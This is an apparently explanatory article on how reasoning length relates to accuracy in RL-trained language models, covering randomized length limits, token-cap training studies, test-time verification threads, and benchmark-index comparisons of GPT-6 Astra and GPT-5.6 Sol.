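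The score is one for a correct program and zero for a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues drew L evenly from between 60,000 and 90,000 tokens. A correct answer of up to 60,000 tokens therefore earns the full reward, and the average reward for a longer one is:

reward = (90,000 − length) / 30,000

At 90,000 tokens it reaches zero and stays there.

| Length of a correct answer | Fixed limit | Random limit, on average |
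|---|---|---|
| 50,000 tokens | 1 | 1 |
| 66,000 tokens | 1 | 0.8 |
| 75,000 tokens | 1 | 0.5 |
| 87,000 tokens | 1 | 0.1 |
| 93,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |

Correct answers of 50,000 and 87,000 tokens earn the same reward under the fixed limit, but under the random limit the shorter one earns ten times as much on average. Wrong answers earn nothing at any length, so the model can still reason at length on problems it has not yet solved.

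The line could be steeper because later answers became shorter, even if each extra token was no more useful. Suppose a run goes from 25% accuracy at 40,000 tokens to 33% at 70,000, a gain of about 10 points per doubling. If the random limit shortens the later answers to 60,000 tokens without changing accuracy, the slope rises to about 14 points per doubling. Users would benefit from getting the same accuracy with fewer tokens, but the best score would be no higher.

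The average length also combines correct and wrong answers, whose lengths can change differently. *Residual Advantage* (2026) reports training a smaller model with a length penalty that applied only to correct answers. Correct answers stayed below about 4,000 tokens on average, while wrong ones grew to between 9,000 and 12,000, close to the limit. The overall average in such a run depends partly on how many problems the model gets wrong. Separate averages for correct and wrong answers would show whether randomized clipping had the same effect.

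### From a training path to one model's curve

The five-point lead after the verification warm-up, about 23 of the 456 problems, is an upward shift between two checkpoints with similar average answer lengths. But each line follows a model through training, so it does not show how any one checkpoint would do at other lengths.

Other log-linear results have the same limitation. *Magistral* (2025), from the French company Mistral, took a trained model and shifted its weights along the two main directions they had moved during RL. Across the altered models, reward rose with the logarithm of average answer length between 1,500 and 8,000 tokens. Each point was again a different model. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found correlations of 0.87 and 0.97 between accuracy and answer length across the training runs of two models. It warns that longer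 reasoning could cause the higher accuracy or result from better training, or that one change in the model could produce both.

Zhang and colleagues saw the log-linear trend in all their RL set-ups but did not claim that it holds elsewhere. Answers do not always grow longer during RL. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median answer length of two other models, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, fell during training.

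The ByteDance study includes one comparison of fixed checkpoints at matched token budgets, though the extra tokens are used for more attempts instead of longer ones. The researchers sampled up to 256 programs per problem from three checkpoints and counted a problem as solved if any program passed the tests. The checkpoints from before and after the verification warm-up both reached 57% to 59%. The third checkpoint, which was then trained with RL to write programs, reached about 73% and led at every total number of tokens. This RL training therefore produced a gain that the earlier checkpoints did not match even with 256 attempts. But the test assumes someone can pick out the correct program, and it does not show what a longer chain of thought would achieve.

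Budget forcing would show how each checkpoint's accuracy depends on the length of its reasoning. Qi, Liu and colleagues (*Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, 2025) ran this kind of test on a small mathematics model trained with a method related to randomized clipping. During training, they cut the model's reasoning at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens and rewarded correct answers at each cut. They then tested the trained model at 32 budgets up to 8,000 tokens. Across that range, it was more accurate than a model trained with ordinary GRPO, so the whole curve shifted upward. A version rewarded only at the full 8,000 tokens also beat GRPO throughout, so much of the gain came from other changes to the training. The version that gave every budget equal weight did best at short lengths.

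ByteDance has also tested Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, a released model from the same family, at different thinking budgets, which users can set. According to ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS-36B-Base-woSyn* (2025), the model's scores on AIME and LiveCodeBench rise with the budget, while its scores on IFEval, an easier test of following instructions, fluctuate. Curves like these for the checkpoints with and without the verification warm-up would show whether the five-point lead holds at other lengths.

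### Comparing recipes from early checkpoints

Zhang and colleagues propose using the line to choose between training recipes without finishing every run. A lab would fit a line to each recipe's early checkpoints and compare the lines' starting points and slopes.

For example, suppose recipe A reaches 20% at 20,000 tokens and gains eight points per doubling, while recipe B reaches 15% and gains 12. Recipe A looks better at first, but the lines meet at about 48,000 tokens, and at 80,000 recipe B leads 39% to 36%. If B's true slope is 10 points per doubling, however, the lines meet at about 113,000 tokens, beyond the limit in the original runs. A small error in a slope can therefore reverse the choice of recipe, and the lines may also stop being straight.

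The method is also awkward for recipes that keep answers short, because a model that becomes more accurate while its answers stay the same length traces a vertical path with no useful slope. Two recipes can also follow the same line after very different numbers of training steps, which the chart does not show. A laboratory with a fixed budget would need a second chart of accuracy against training compute.

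### The cost of longer training answers

The ByteDance researchers could not keep lengthening answers during training. With full attention, a model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the answer's length. Once answers averaged about 100,000 tokens, a training step took around four hours on 256 A100 chips. At that rate, 100 steps would take nearly 17 days. If each step still had 512 attempts, each attempt took about two chip-hours.

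They turned instead to a system that generates many shorter answers at test time. It can run up to 16 threads, each of which works on the problem separately:

1. The model writes a program.
2. It judges the program eight times. If all eight verdicts are positive, the thread stops.
3. Otherwise, it revises the program using one of the negative verdicts, then judges it again, for up to 16 rounds.

At the end, the system submits the program with the most positive verdicts. It can't take a majority vote, as it could on math problems, because two correct programs may look completely different.

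The researchers also trained the model on this whole process, rewarding each program and each verdict separately. The table gives its approximate results.

| Method | Tokens per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 60,000 | 34% |
| Several threads, one round each | 160,000 | 45% |
| One thread, several rounds | 160,000 | 49% |
| One thread, up to 16 rounds | 500,000 | 55% |
| 16 threads, up to 16 rounds each | 7.6 million | 61% |

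GPT-5 at high effort scored about 46% on the same problems. Increasing the tokens from 60,000 to 160,000 in one thread added 15 points, while increasing them from 500,000 to 7.6 million added only six. Part of the difficulty is choosing the right program. In a smaller test with eight threads and no revisions, at least one program was correct on about 54% of problems, but the system chose a correct one on only 48%.

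Training on the whole process also made a model's curve cross that of a model that had learned verification and programming in separate stages. With one answer, the model trained in stages scored 38%, four points more than the model trained on the whole process. The latter caught up at about two million tokens and finished ahead, 61% to 60%. This compares two fixed models over a wide range of token budgets, but the final one-point lead is only about five problems.

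### Why sequential and parallel tokens need separate labels

Zhang and colleagues plot both halves of their work on one chart with a single token axis. The chart shows successive training checkpoints from 20,000 to 60,000 tokens, then one finished model from 60,000 to 7.6 million as the system gives it more rounds and threads. A company has to keep training the model to move right on the first part, but a user can move right on the second part just by paying for more tokens.

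The tokens in the second part also differ in how long users wait for them. The 7.6 million tokens are spread over 16 threads, or about 475,000 per thread. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, 16 equal threads running in parallel would take about 80 minutes, while generating all the tokens one after another would take about 21 hours. Even the system's "sequential" results include some parallel work, because the eight verdicts in each round do not depend on one another.

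*Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025) reports two token budgets. The sequential budget counts tokens on the path to the final answer, as a measure of waiting time. The total budget counts every token the system reads or writes, including discarded attempts, as a measure of compute. The paper's method writes several drafts in parallel, summarises them and then writes a new answer. On AIME 2024, it beat a single long chain of thought by 11 points at the same sequential budget, but it used more tokens in total, which a chart of the sequential budget alone would not show.

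The label should also state what the model does with the extra sequential tokens. In the ByteDance study, revising a program after a negative verdict worked better than starting separate attempts at every budget tested. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) found a similar advantage of 6.6 to 8.9 points for revising answers on GPQA Diamond, at total budgets from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. But *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found the reverse when it extended a single chain of thought by repeatedly telling models to wait and think more. With one small model on school-level mathematics, extending the reasoning from 385 tokens to 16,000 lowered accuracy by 11.8%, while using the same 16,000 tokens for parallel attempts raised it by 10.1%.

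## JetBrains Research: training under a token cap can make the curves cross

In November 2026, Zavidnyi and colleagues at JetBrains Research published curves for fixed models at a range of token budgets, before and after RL, whereas the ByteDance researchers had mostly followed models through training. Training under a tight token cap made three small models much more accurate near the cap. But when allowed many more tokens, the trained models did worse than the original models.

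They call this effect budget internalization. A model has internalized its training cap if its accuracy and answer length largely stop rising once the token limit exceeds that cap, while the original model still writes more and gets more questions right.

### Three models before and after training

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma4-E2B and Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on DeepScaleR, a set of competition mathematics problems, using GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Each run lasted up to 300 steps, and at each step the model made eight attempts at each of 32 problems. As in the ByteDance study, only correct answers finished within the cap earned a reward. The caps were 4,000 and 8,000 tokens for Qwen, and 1,000 and 2,000 for the other two models. All of these caps are well below the usual length of the models' AIME answers.

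For the AIME tests, the researchers let each checkpoint write up to 64,000 tokens per answer, then scored it at each smaller budget by counting only the correct answers it had finished within that budget. The resulting curve cannot fall as the budget grows, because a correct answer finished within 8,000 tokens also counts at 64,000. At most, it can flatten while another model's curve keeps rising.

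The table gives the change in AIME accuracy, averaged over three seeds. The largest budget is 64,000 tokens for Qwen and 16,000 for the others, and the answer lengths are averages at that budget.

| Model and training cap | Change at the cap | Change at the largest budget | Answer length before | Answer length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4,000 | +34.8 points | −30.2 points | 27,300 | 5,000 |
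| Qwen, 8,000 | +42.4 points | −24.6 points | 27,300 | 6,200 |
| Gemma, 1,000 | +10.9 points | −24.8 points | 6,900 | 1,100 |
| Gemma, 2,000 | +14.8 points | −20.6 points | 6,900 | 1,900 |
| Nemotron, 1,000 | +23.3 points | −25.4 points | 6,100 | 1,000 |
| Nemotron, 2,000 | +12.6 points | −13.1 points | 6,100 | 2,000 |

All 18 runs gained accuracy at the small budget and lost it at the large one, whether the researchers tested the final checkpoint or the one with the best validation score. The models also lost accuracy at the large budget after training on 104 kinds of automatically generated puzzles. Nemotron gained only 0.6 points at its cap from the puzzles but lost 10.6 points at 16,000 tokens.

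Zavidnyi and colleagues call each starting model the "base" model, a term that often means a model fresh from pre-training. According to its model card, however, Qwen3.5-4B has already been through post-training and thinks before answering by default. The card advises leaving room for at least 128,000 tokens to preserve its thinking abilities. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a short, tightly capped RL run on a model that already had this training. We can't use it to estimate how much RL adds to a model that has not yet learned to reason at length.

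### Where the curves cross

The researchers tested one of the Qwen runs with the 8,000-token cap more thoroughly, with 16 attempts at each AIME problem.

| Token cap in the test | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3% | 9.2% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| After RL | 22.7% | 50.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Upward shift, in points | +22 | +41 | +22 | −9 | −22 |

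The curves cross between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, at about 26,000 if we join the measured points with straight lines on a logarithmic axis. If we use the averages over three seeds, the curves cross at about 24,000 tokens, or at about 20,000 for the models trained with the 4,000-token cap.

These locations are approximate because each mid-range score is uncertain by about ten points either way. The nine-point deficit at 32,000 tokens is not convincing by itself. The deficit at 64,000 is much more convincing because the best validation checkpoints from all three seeds scored between 51% and 56%, more than 20 points below the starting model.

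Testing these two models only at 8,000 tokens would show a gain of 41 points from training, while testing only at 64,000 would show a loss of 22. The leftward shift is steadier between 10% and 50% accuracy, where, by the same interpolation, the trained model needs about a third as many tokens as the starting model. But the trained model doesn't reach 60% at any budget, while the starting model does at about 28,000 tokens.

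The original model scores 9.2% with 8,000 tokens, and the trained model scores 56.5% with 64,000, a gain of 47 points. Training alone adds 41 points and the larger budget alone adds 70, so the combined gain is about 64 points less than their sum (an interaction of −64). If we divide the gain between training and longer answers by averaging over the order in which the two changes are made, we attribute about nine points to training, even though it lowered the score by 22 points at 64,000 tokens.

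The budgets on this chart are caps, and the trained model uses far fewer tokens than the larger ones allow. If we plot the three-seed averages against the tokens each model uses, the trained model's curve is higher throughout its range, but it ends at about 6,000 tokens and 54% accuracy. The starting model needs an average of about 18,000 tokens per answer to reach 54%.

The curves cross when a user sets a cap and lets the model decide when to stop. Whether they would also cross if both models used the same number of tokens depends on how accurate the trained model would be if it wrote much longer answers.

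### How much of the gain comes from finishing in time

When testers count unfinished answers as wrong, the score is a product of two numbers:

accuracy = share of answers finished × accuracy of the finished answers

Training can raise the share of attempts that finish within the cap or the accuracy of the finished answers. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) tracks both for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics under a cap of about 8,000 tokens. At the start, about 40% of the model's attempts hit the cap. Its training accuracy rose over the first 100 steps mainly because fewer attempts hit the cap, while the accuracy of the finished answers fell sharply. The finished answers began to improve only after that.

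The JetBrains training raised the share of AIME answers that Qwen3.5-4B finished within 8,000 tokens from 5% to two-thirds. Within 64,000 tokens, the model finished 93% before training and all of them afterwards. The higher completion rate can therefore explain much of the accuracy gain at 8,000 tokens, but it can't explain any of the loss at 64,000.

A model tends to finish easy problems first, so the finished answers alone don't show how much the reasoning improved. Zavidnyi and colleagues therefore used budget forcing, which means ending the starting model's reasoning at the cap and giving it a few more tokens to answer.

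At a cap of 4,000 tokens, forcing an answer raised the starting model's score by 8.9 points on AIME, to 9.4%, and by 56.2 points on GPQA Diamond, to 60.3%. The models trained at that cap scored 35.9% and 67.2% without forcing. The gain from forcing was therefore about a quarter of the gain from training on AIME and nearly nine-tenths of it on GPQA Diamond.

Guessing explains part of the difference. GPQA questions have four options, and the starting model ran out of tokens on 96% of its attempts, so random guesses on those attempts would have added about 24 points. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is almost never right.

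The next table shows the same comparison at 8,000 tokens. The first two columns of scores include a small extra allowance for the final answer. They also come from fewer attempts than the detailed AIME results above, so the starting model's AIME score differs slightly.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Starting model, forced to answer | Trained at 8,000 tokens | Share of the gain recovered by forcing |
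|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 5.6% | 21.7% | 50.2% | 36% |
| GPQA Diamond | 31.3% | 66.8% | 73.1% | 85% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 19.6% | 29.5% | 36.2% | 60% |

On GPQA Diamond, a user could get most of the benefit at this budget without training. Some serving software already supports this. For example, NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)* describes a setting that counts a model's thinking tokens and makes it start its final answer at a chosen limit.

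On AIME, the trained model is still 28 points ahead of the forced answers. The true gap may be larger, because the trained model also ran out of tokens on a third of its attempts and the researchers did not force answers on those. This part of the gain probably reflects more concise reasoning, because the starting model could already solve most of the AIME problems with 64,000 tokens and the trained model solves many of them with far fewer.

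Zavidnyi and colleagues found that forcing works less well on some models. With a 4,000-token cap on GPQA Diamond, forcing raised Nemotron's accuracy by 21.9 points but lowered Gemma's by 3.0.

A stricter way to compare reasoning is to look only at questions that neither version has finished when the tester stops both. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba compared prompts and effort settings this way in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (2026). When they stopped the gpt-oss models at 512 tokens, lower effort was more accurate than high effort, mostly because it had finished more often. The differences among unfinished attempts were smaller and mixed.

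They also told another model, Qwen3-14B, to be concise and give a usable answer early. At 512 tokens, this raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, by 3.8 points. In pairs where neither attempt had finished, the gain was 2.7 points, so the instruction also seems to have improved the reasoning up to that point. JetBrains Research has released its trained checkpoints, so anyone could run this comparison on them.

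*GlyphBench* (2026) reports that RL on its own tasks reduced the share of answers cut off at a 32,000-token cap from 22.6% to 6.5%, and shortened the average answer from 12,100 tokens to 7,700. Training on mathematics or code also reduced that share, so the reduction alone could not explain the differences in accuracy between these kinds of training.

### Making the trained model continue

If the trained model had only learned to stop early, making it continue should restore some of the lost accuracy. Zavidnyi and colleagues tested this on the Qwen checkpoint trained with a 4,000-token cap. They replaced its final answer with the word "Wait" up to four times per answer and let it use up to 64,000 tokens.

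The model wrote about 2,600 more tokens per answer on AIME and got no more problems right. It gained 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench. With a 4,000-token cap, continuing lowered its AIME accuracy by 36 points, probably because the extra reasoning pushed its answers past the cap.

The researchers concluded that training had both compressed the model's reasoning and taught it to stop sooner. The test supports this over a short range of answer lengths. Even with the extra tokens, the model's AIME answers averaged only about 7,600 tokens, compared with 27,300 for the starting model, so we still don't know how it would perform at the starting model's length.

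Adding "Wait" is also a crude way to get more reasoning. In one example from the study, the model had already found the right answer but kept checking it. *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, by Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul, found that the method helps in some cases but not others. Applying the method to the starting model at a similar length would help show whether the training or the method itself was to blame.

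### Smaller losses on science and programming

The researchers also tested the mathematics-trained models on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. When tested with a 64,000-token cap, the Qwen model trained at 8,000 tokens scored 2.2 points below the starting model on GPQA Diamond and 1.0 point below it on LiveCodeBench. Its average answer length fell from 11,150 tokens to 4,560 on GPQA Diamond and from 38,320 to 8,310 on LiveCodeBench. The version trained at 4,000 tokens lost about nine points on each benchmark.

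The loss of 2.2 points on GPQA Diamond is about four of its 198 questions, and most users would accept it to get answers less than half as long. Nemotron trained at 2,000 tokens even improved by 4.0 points at the largest budget. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that these tasks often need less reasoning than AIME, so the starting models used more tokens than necessary. They had only one training seed for these tests, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

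The one-point loss on LiveCodeBench is less reassuring, since the gap is that small largely because the test stopped too soon. At 64,000 tokens, 45% of the starting model's attempts were unfinished, and all of these counted as wrong. When the researchers forced it to answer, with up to 1,024 more tokens to write the program, its accuracy rose from 44.4% to 54.3%. The trained model finished all its answers and scored 43.4%, so it trails by about 11 points if we include the forced answers.

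### What makes training lower the ceiling

To find the cause, Zavidnyi and colleagues repeated the Qwen run with the 8,000-token cap, changing one part of the RL method at a time. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions. The table gives the change in AIME accuracy from the starting model. They ran each version with one seed, so small differences between rows mean little.

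| Training method | Change at 8,000 tokens | Change at 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | +41.3 points | −22.3 points |
| Easier problems | +11.6 points | −6.8 points |
| Harder problems | +34.2 points | −24.2 points |
| Unfinished attempts ignored | +29.2 points | −19.1 points |
| Extra penalty near the cap | +35.0 points | −28.8 points |
| Forced answers during training | −2.2 points | −1.6 points |
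| Equal weight for every token | +39.3 points | −23.1 points |
| Weak penalty for drift | +37.9 points | −22.5 points |
| Strong penalty for drift | +23.2 points | −8.6 points |
| Imitating naturally short solutions | −1.4 points | +4.3 points |
| Imitating solutions cut short | +9.3 points | −38.4 points |

**Problem difficulty.** The easier problems came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Before training, Qwen3.5-4B failed to finish 24% of them within 8,000 tokens, compared with 79% of the standard problems and 99% of the harder set. Training on GSM8K reduced accuracy much less at 64,000 tokens, but it gave less than a third of the gain at the cap.

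The researchers attribute this difference to how often attempts hit the cap, but the problem sets also differ in other ways. The starting model already solved 92% of GSM8K with 64,000 tokens, so it had little left to learn. The damage also hardly increased from the standard set to the harder one, even though many more attempts went unfinished.

Easy problems can still be useful in a mixed set. *Shorter but not Worse* (2025) reports that weighting moderately easy problems more heavily, under a 16,000-token cap, nearly halved the length of another four-billion-parameter model's solutions without lowering its accuracy on AIME 2025.

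*DAPO* (2025) proposed either ignoring unfinished attempts or using a penalty that grows gradually with length, instead of simply scoring unfinished attempts as wrong. In the JetBrains version of the penalty, the deduction rose from zero to one over the last 512 tokens before the cap, which made the loss at 64,000 tokens slightly worse. The JetBrains researchers did not test ByteDance Seed's randomized limit, which also reduces the average reward for answers near the cap.

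Ignoring unfinished attempts reduced both the gain and the loss, but the loss was still 19 points. Unfinished attempts no longer made the model less likely to write at length, but training still rewarded only correct attempts that fit within 8,000 tokens. The effect may also depend on the cap. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that ignoring unfinished attempts helped most at short caps, made almost no difference at 24,000 tokens, and worked less well than penalising them at 32,000.

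The third approach was to force an answer from each unfinished attempt during training and reward it if correct. This almost eliminated the loss, but the gain disappeared too. However, the AIME test still counted unfinished answers as wrong, so the score would not reflect any improvement in answering when interrupted, which is what this training rewarded. It would be worth testing this version with forced answers as well.

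GRPO averages the training signal over each answer's length, which gives each token more weight in a short answer than in a long one. This could favour short correct answers, but removing the difference in weight changed the results by only a point or two, so the weighting is probably not the cause here.

The researchers also added a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which discourages the trained model's token probabilities from moving far from the original ones. The weak penalty had little effect. The strong penalty, ten times larger, kept 56% of the standard gain at 8,000 tokens with 39% of the loss at 64,000, while GSM8K kept 28% of the gain with 30% of the loss. The strong penalty also moved the crossing from about 26,000 tokens to about 40,000, so it may be the best compromise for a model used at both small and large token budgets.

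The last two versions used supervised training on the model's own correct solutions instead of RL. One set contained solutions that had ended naturally within 4,000 tokens. For the other, the researchers cut longer attempts at about 4,000 tokens, forced an answer, and kept those that were correct. Training on the first set did no harm, but training on the second caused the largest loss in the table. This suggests that a model can internalize a token budget without RL.

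The researchers say the two sets differ only in whether the reasoning ended naturally, but the attempts that run past 4,000 tokens probably also come from harder problems. A model trained on the second set also learns to answer in the middle of an unfinished argument, which is unusual.

These results don't explain why the RL runs did damage. The correct attempts that standard RL rewards also end naturally within the cap, and imitating such solutions in the supervised run did no harm. Punishing the long attempts explains only part of the damage, since most of it remained when the researchers ignored those attempts instead. RL may do harm because it repeats the selection hundreds of times, so each step rewards the shorter successes of a model whose answers have already become shorter in earlier steps, whereas the supervised run used solutions from the starting model only.

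Zavidnyi and colleagues conclude that the lengths of the rewarded answers matter more than any single term in the GRPO formula. They can't tell whether the model has learned something like the cap or has just become more likely to write short answers. None of their versions kept both the full gain at 8,000 tokens and the starting model's accuracy at 64,000.

### Longer caps and larger models

The Skywork team trained under a similar cap and did not see this loss. After training with an 8,000-token limit, its seven-billion-parameter model had about the same AIME 2024 accuracy as before when allowed 32,000 tokens. Its average answer fell from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. When the team raised the cap in later stages, the answers grew longer and accuracy improved.

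At first, the Skywork model wrote much shorter answers than Qwen3.5-4B and about 40% of its training attempts hit the cap, so the cap restricted it less. The JetBrains researchers did not raise the cap during training, so their results don't show whether a later stage with more tokens could repair the damage.

A separate JetBrains experiment also suggests that the loss shrinks as the cap rises. The researchers trained two more Qwen models with the cap stated in the prompt, then tested them with no cap stated and up to 64,000 tokens available. The model trained with a 4,000-token cap scored 52.2% on AIME and the one trained with a 16,000-token cap scored 65.0%, compared with 76.1% for the starting model.

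The cap's length relative to the model's answers may matter more than its absolute length. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) develops this idea mathematically and finds that learning is most efficient at a relative budget of 1.5 to 2. In the main JetBrains experiment, the cap was 8,000 tokens, while the starting model's answers to the training problems had a median length of about 19,000 tokens.

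Researchers often choose short caps to save computing power. The *PAEC* (2026) experiments used a cap of 3,072 tokens for this reason, and about a tenth of the model's attempts hit the cap at the start of training. A study with such a cap could miss a loss of accuracy at larger token budgets if it tested only near the cap.

There is no evidence yet that frontier training has the same effect. The JetBrains models have only four to five billion active parameters, and the researchers used only GRPO and its variants for RL. DeepSeek and ByteDance trained much larger models with caps of 32,768 tokens or more. Even a cap that high can be restrictive if answers are long enough, as may have happened in ByteDance's basic run.

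## GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor: reading the curves of released models

Outsiders can't test checkpoints of the largest commercial models, but they can run a released model at each of its effort settings. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, does this and plots the scores against the number of tokens used. Its comparison of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol changed greatly within a week, although both models stayed the same.

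The vertical axis of these charts is the company's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of scores on nine or ten benchmarks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, six of the nine in version 5 let the model use tools, so one task can take many turns. The horizontal axis shows output tokens per task, which cover everything the model writes along the way. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)* defines this as a weighted average too:

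output tokens per task = sum over benchmarks of (weight × average output tokens per task)

Each effort setting gives one point on a model's curve. The next table, from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, shows Astra's curve on version 5 of the index. The token counts are totals across all the benchmarks.

| Effort | Output tokens | Score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.3 million | 43 | 3.1 |
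| Medium | 18.2 million | 52 | 6.6 |
| High | 25.6 million | 55 | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 32.3 million | 55 | 9.4 |
| Max | 54.3 million | 57 | 19.2 |

The score rises by about 11 points per doubling of tokens between low and medium effort, and by about two points per doubling between high and max.

Artificial Analysis also marks the Pareto frontier. A setting is on it if no other tested setting scores at least as high with fewer tokens, or higher with the same number. The company draws a similar frontier for cost. In July, GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper relative of Sol, had no setting on the cost frontier. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), for every Terra setting, some setting of Sol or of the still cheaper Luna scored higher for no more money, or the same for less.

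The frontier usually joins points from several models, so its slope does not show how much any one model gains from extra tokens. The frontier also depends on which other models the company has tested.

### From a tie to a six-point lead

On the day of Astra's release, Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, quoted Artificial Analysis's first result, in which Astra and Sol both scored 61. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for Sol on version 4.1.1 of the index. Astra had used fewer tokens, so the two results looked like a leftward shift with almost no upward shift.

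The next day, Artificial Analysis replaced the index with version 4.2, on which Astra led by four points. By 9 September the index was at version 4.3, and the lead was six points, 53 to 47, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Both scores were lower than before because the new tests were harder. Astra at max effort still used fewer tokens than Sol at max effort. Unless Sol would do better by writing less, Astra's curve on version 4.3 is at least six points higher than Sol's at the number of tokens Astra uses.

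In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, on which the best models had become too accurate to tell apart, and added two tests of professional work, AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. In version 4.3, it adopted a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, which tests tasks done through a computer's command line. It also replaced a test of banking tasks with AutomationBench-AA, which covers a wider range of business software.

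An index score is a weighted average, so Astra's six-point lead over Sol is the weighted average of its leads on the separate tests. The company published enough of the individual results to account for most of that lead. Two of the tests produce Elo ratings, which are based on head-to-head comparisons. On the index's scale, 20 Elo points count as one point.

| Test in version 4.3 | Weight | Astra's lead | Points added to the index |
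|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding false answers | 5% | 41 points | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 19 points | 1.9 |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 90 Elo | 0.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 9 points | 0.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, factual accuracy | 10% | 4 points | 0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | 4 points | 0.4 |
| GDPval-AA v2, professional tasks | 10% | −45 Elo | −0.2 |

About four of the six points come from the first two rows. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, so Astra's lead there is about 13 tasks. The first row measures how often a model admits it doesn't know an answer instead of guessing. Sol guessed wrongly in 92% of such cases and Astra in 51%. This is an improvement for users, but it has little to do with how well a model reasons for a given number of tokens.

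The improvement in guessing cannot explain why the lead grew, because the older index already included it. Guessing counted for 4% of version 4.1, according to the weights Artificial Analysis published in June 2026, which gave Astra about 1.6 points. Since the two models tied on that version, Astra must have done slightly worse than Sol on the other tests combined. GDPval-AA v2, where Astra still trails, then had a weight of 20%. The newer index halved that weight and added tests on which Astra does better, which turned the tie into a lead.

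Both indexes are right about the models. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI reports 96.0% for Astra and 94.6% for Sol. When the older model is this close to the ceiling, a better model can hardly move the curve up, but it can reach the same score with fewer tokens. A test that the older model mostly fails leaves much more room for an upward shift. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of research tasks, OpenAI reports 64.6% for Astra and 22.4% for Sol. This test makes up 15% of version 5, so a gap of that size would alone add 6.3 points to Astra's lead, more than the whole lead on version 4.3.

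Changing the index version also changes the slope of a single model's curve. Going from low to max effort raises Astra's score by 7 points on version 4.3 and by 14 on version 5, so extra effort appears to help Astra only half as much on the older version.

Token counts from different versions are not comparable either. Sol used about 15,000 output tokens per task in July and Astra used 27,000 in September, but this doesn't show that the newer model uses almost twice as many, because the July figure comes from version 4.1, which had different tasks. Also, when the company introduced the measure, it divided all the output tokens by the number of tasks, without weighting the benchmarks.

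One remedy is to keep the old tests and run every new model on them, although they become less informative as models approach the ceiling. Artificial Analysis also publishes a Progress Index, described in its *AI Trends*, which uses item response theory to estimate general capability across its evaluations. This statistical method estimates both the difficulty of test items and the ability of test takers, so it can compare models run on different tests. The company uses fixed levels of the index to track how the cost per task falls over time. However, the progress chart shows only each model's highest-scoring effort setting, so it has one point per model instead of a curve.

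### Comparing the whole curves

The comparisons so far use max effort, which is only the last point on each curve. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. GPT-5.6 Sol* lists the scores at every effort setting on version 4.3.

| Effort | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 28 | 45 |
| Low | 34 | 46 |
| Medium | 39 | 50 |
| High | 42 | 51 |
| Extra high | 44 | 53 |
| Max | 47 | 53 |

Astra's lead over Sol narrows from 17 points to six as effort rises. Effort settings don't match between the models, so these gaps are not upward shifts at equal tokens. But Astra without reasoning scores higher than Sol does at its second-highest setting, so Astra's advantage does not depend on long chains of thought.

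Sol scores no more than 47 at any setting, so we can't measure the leftward shift at a score of 50, which Astra reaches at medium effort. We can estimate the shift at a score of about 46, but only from cost, because the company gives no token count for Sol on this version.

### Tokens, price and cost

The cost of a task is the number of tokens of each kind times the price of that kind, added together. Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Sol costs $4 and $20. The percentage discount for rereading stored text and the percentage surcharge for storing it are the same for both models, so every Astra price is exactly 2.5 times Sol's. Dividing Astra's cost by 2.5 therefore gives what the same tokens would have cost at Sol's prices.

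| Version 4.3 | Sol, max | Astra, low | Astra, max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 47 | 46 | 53 |
| Cost per task | about $2.04 | $0.82 | $3.26 |
| Cost at Sol's prices | about $2.04 | $0.33 | $1.30 |

Sol's cost here is estimated from the company's statement that Astra costs about 60% more at max effort. The bottom row shows token use, with each kind of token weighted by its price. By this measure, Astra at max effort uses about 36% fewer tokens than Sol, but its prices are high enough that it would have to use 60% fewer to match Sol's cost per task.

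Astra at low effort comes within a point of Sol's best score with about a sixth of the tokens and 40% of the cost, so the curve shifts left roughly sixfold in tokens and 2.5-fold in dollars. Both factors would be somewhat smaller at exactly equal scores, since Sol could reach 46 for a little less than its cost at max effort.

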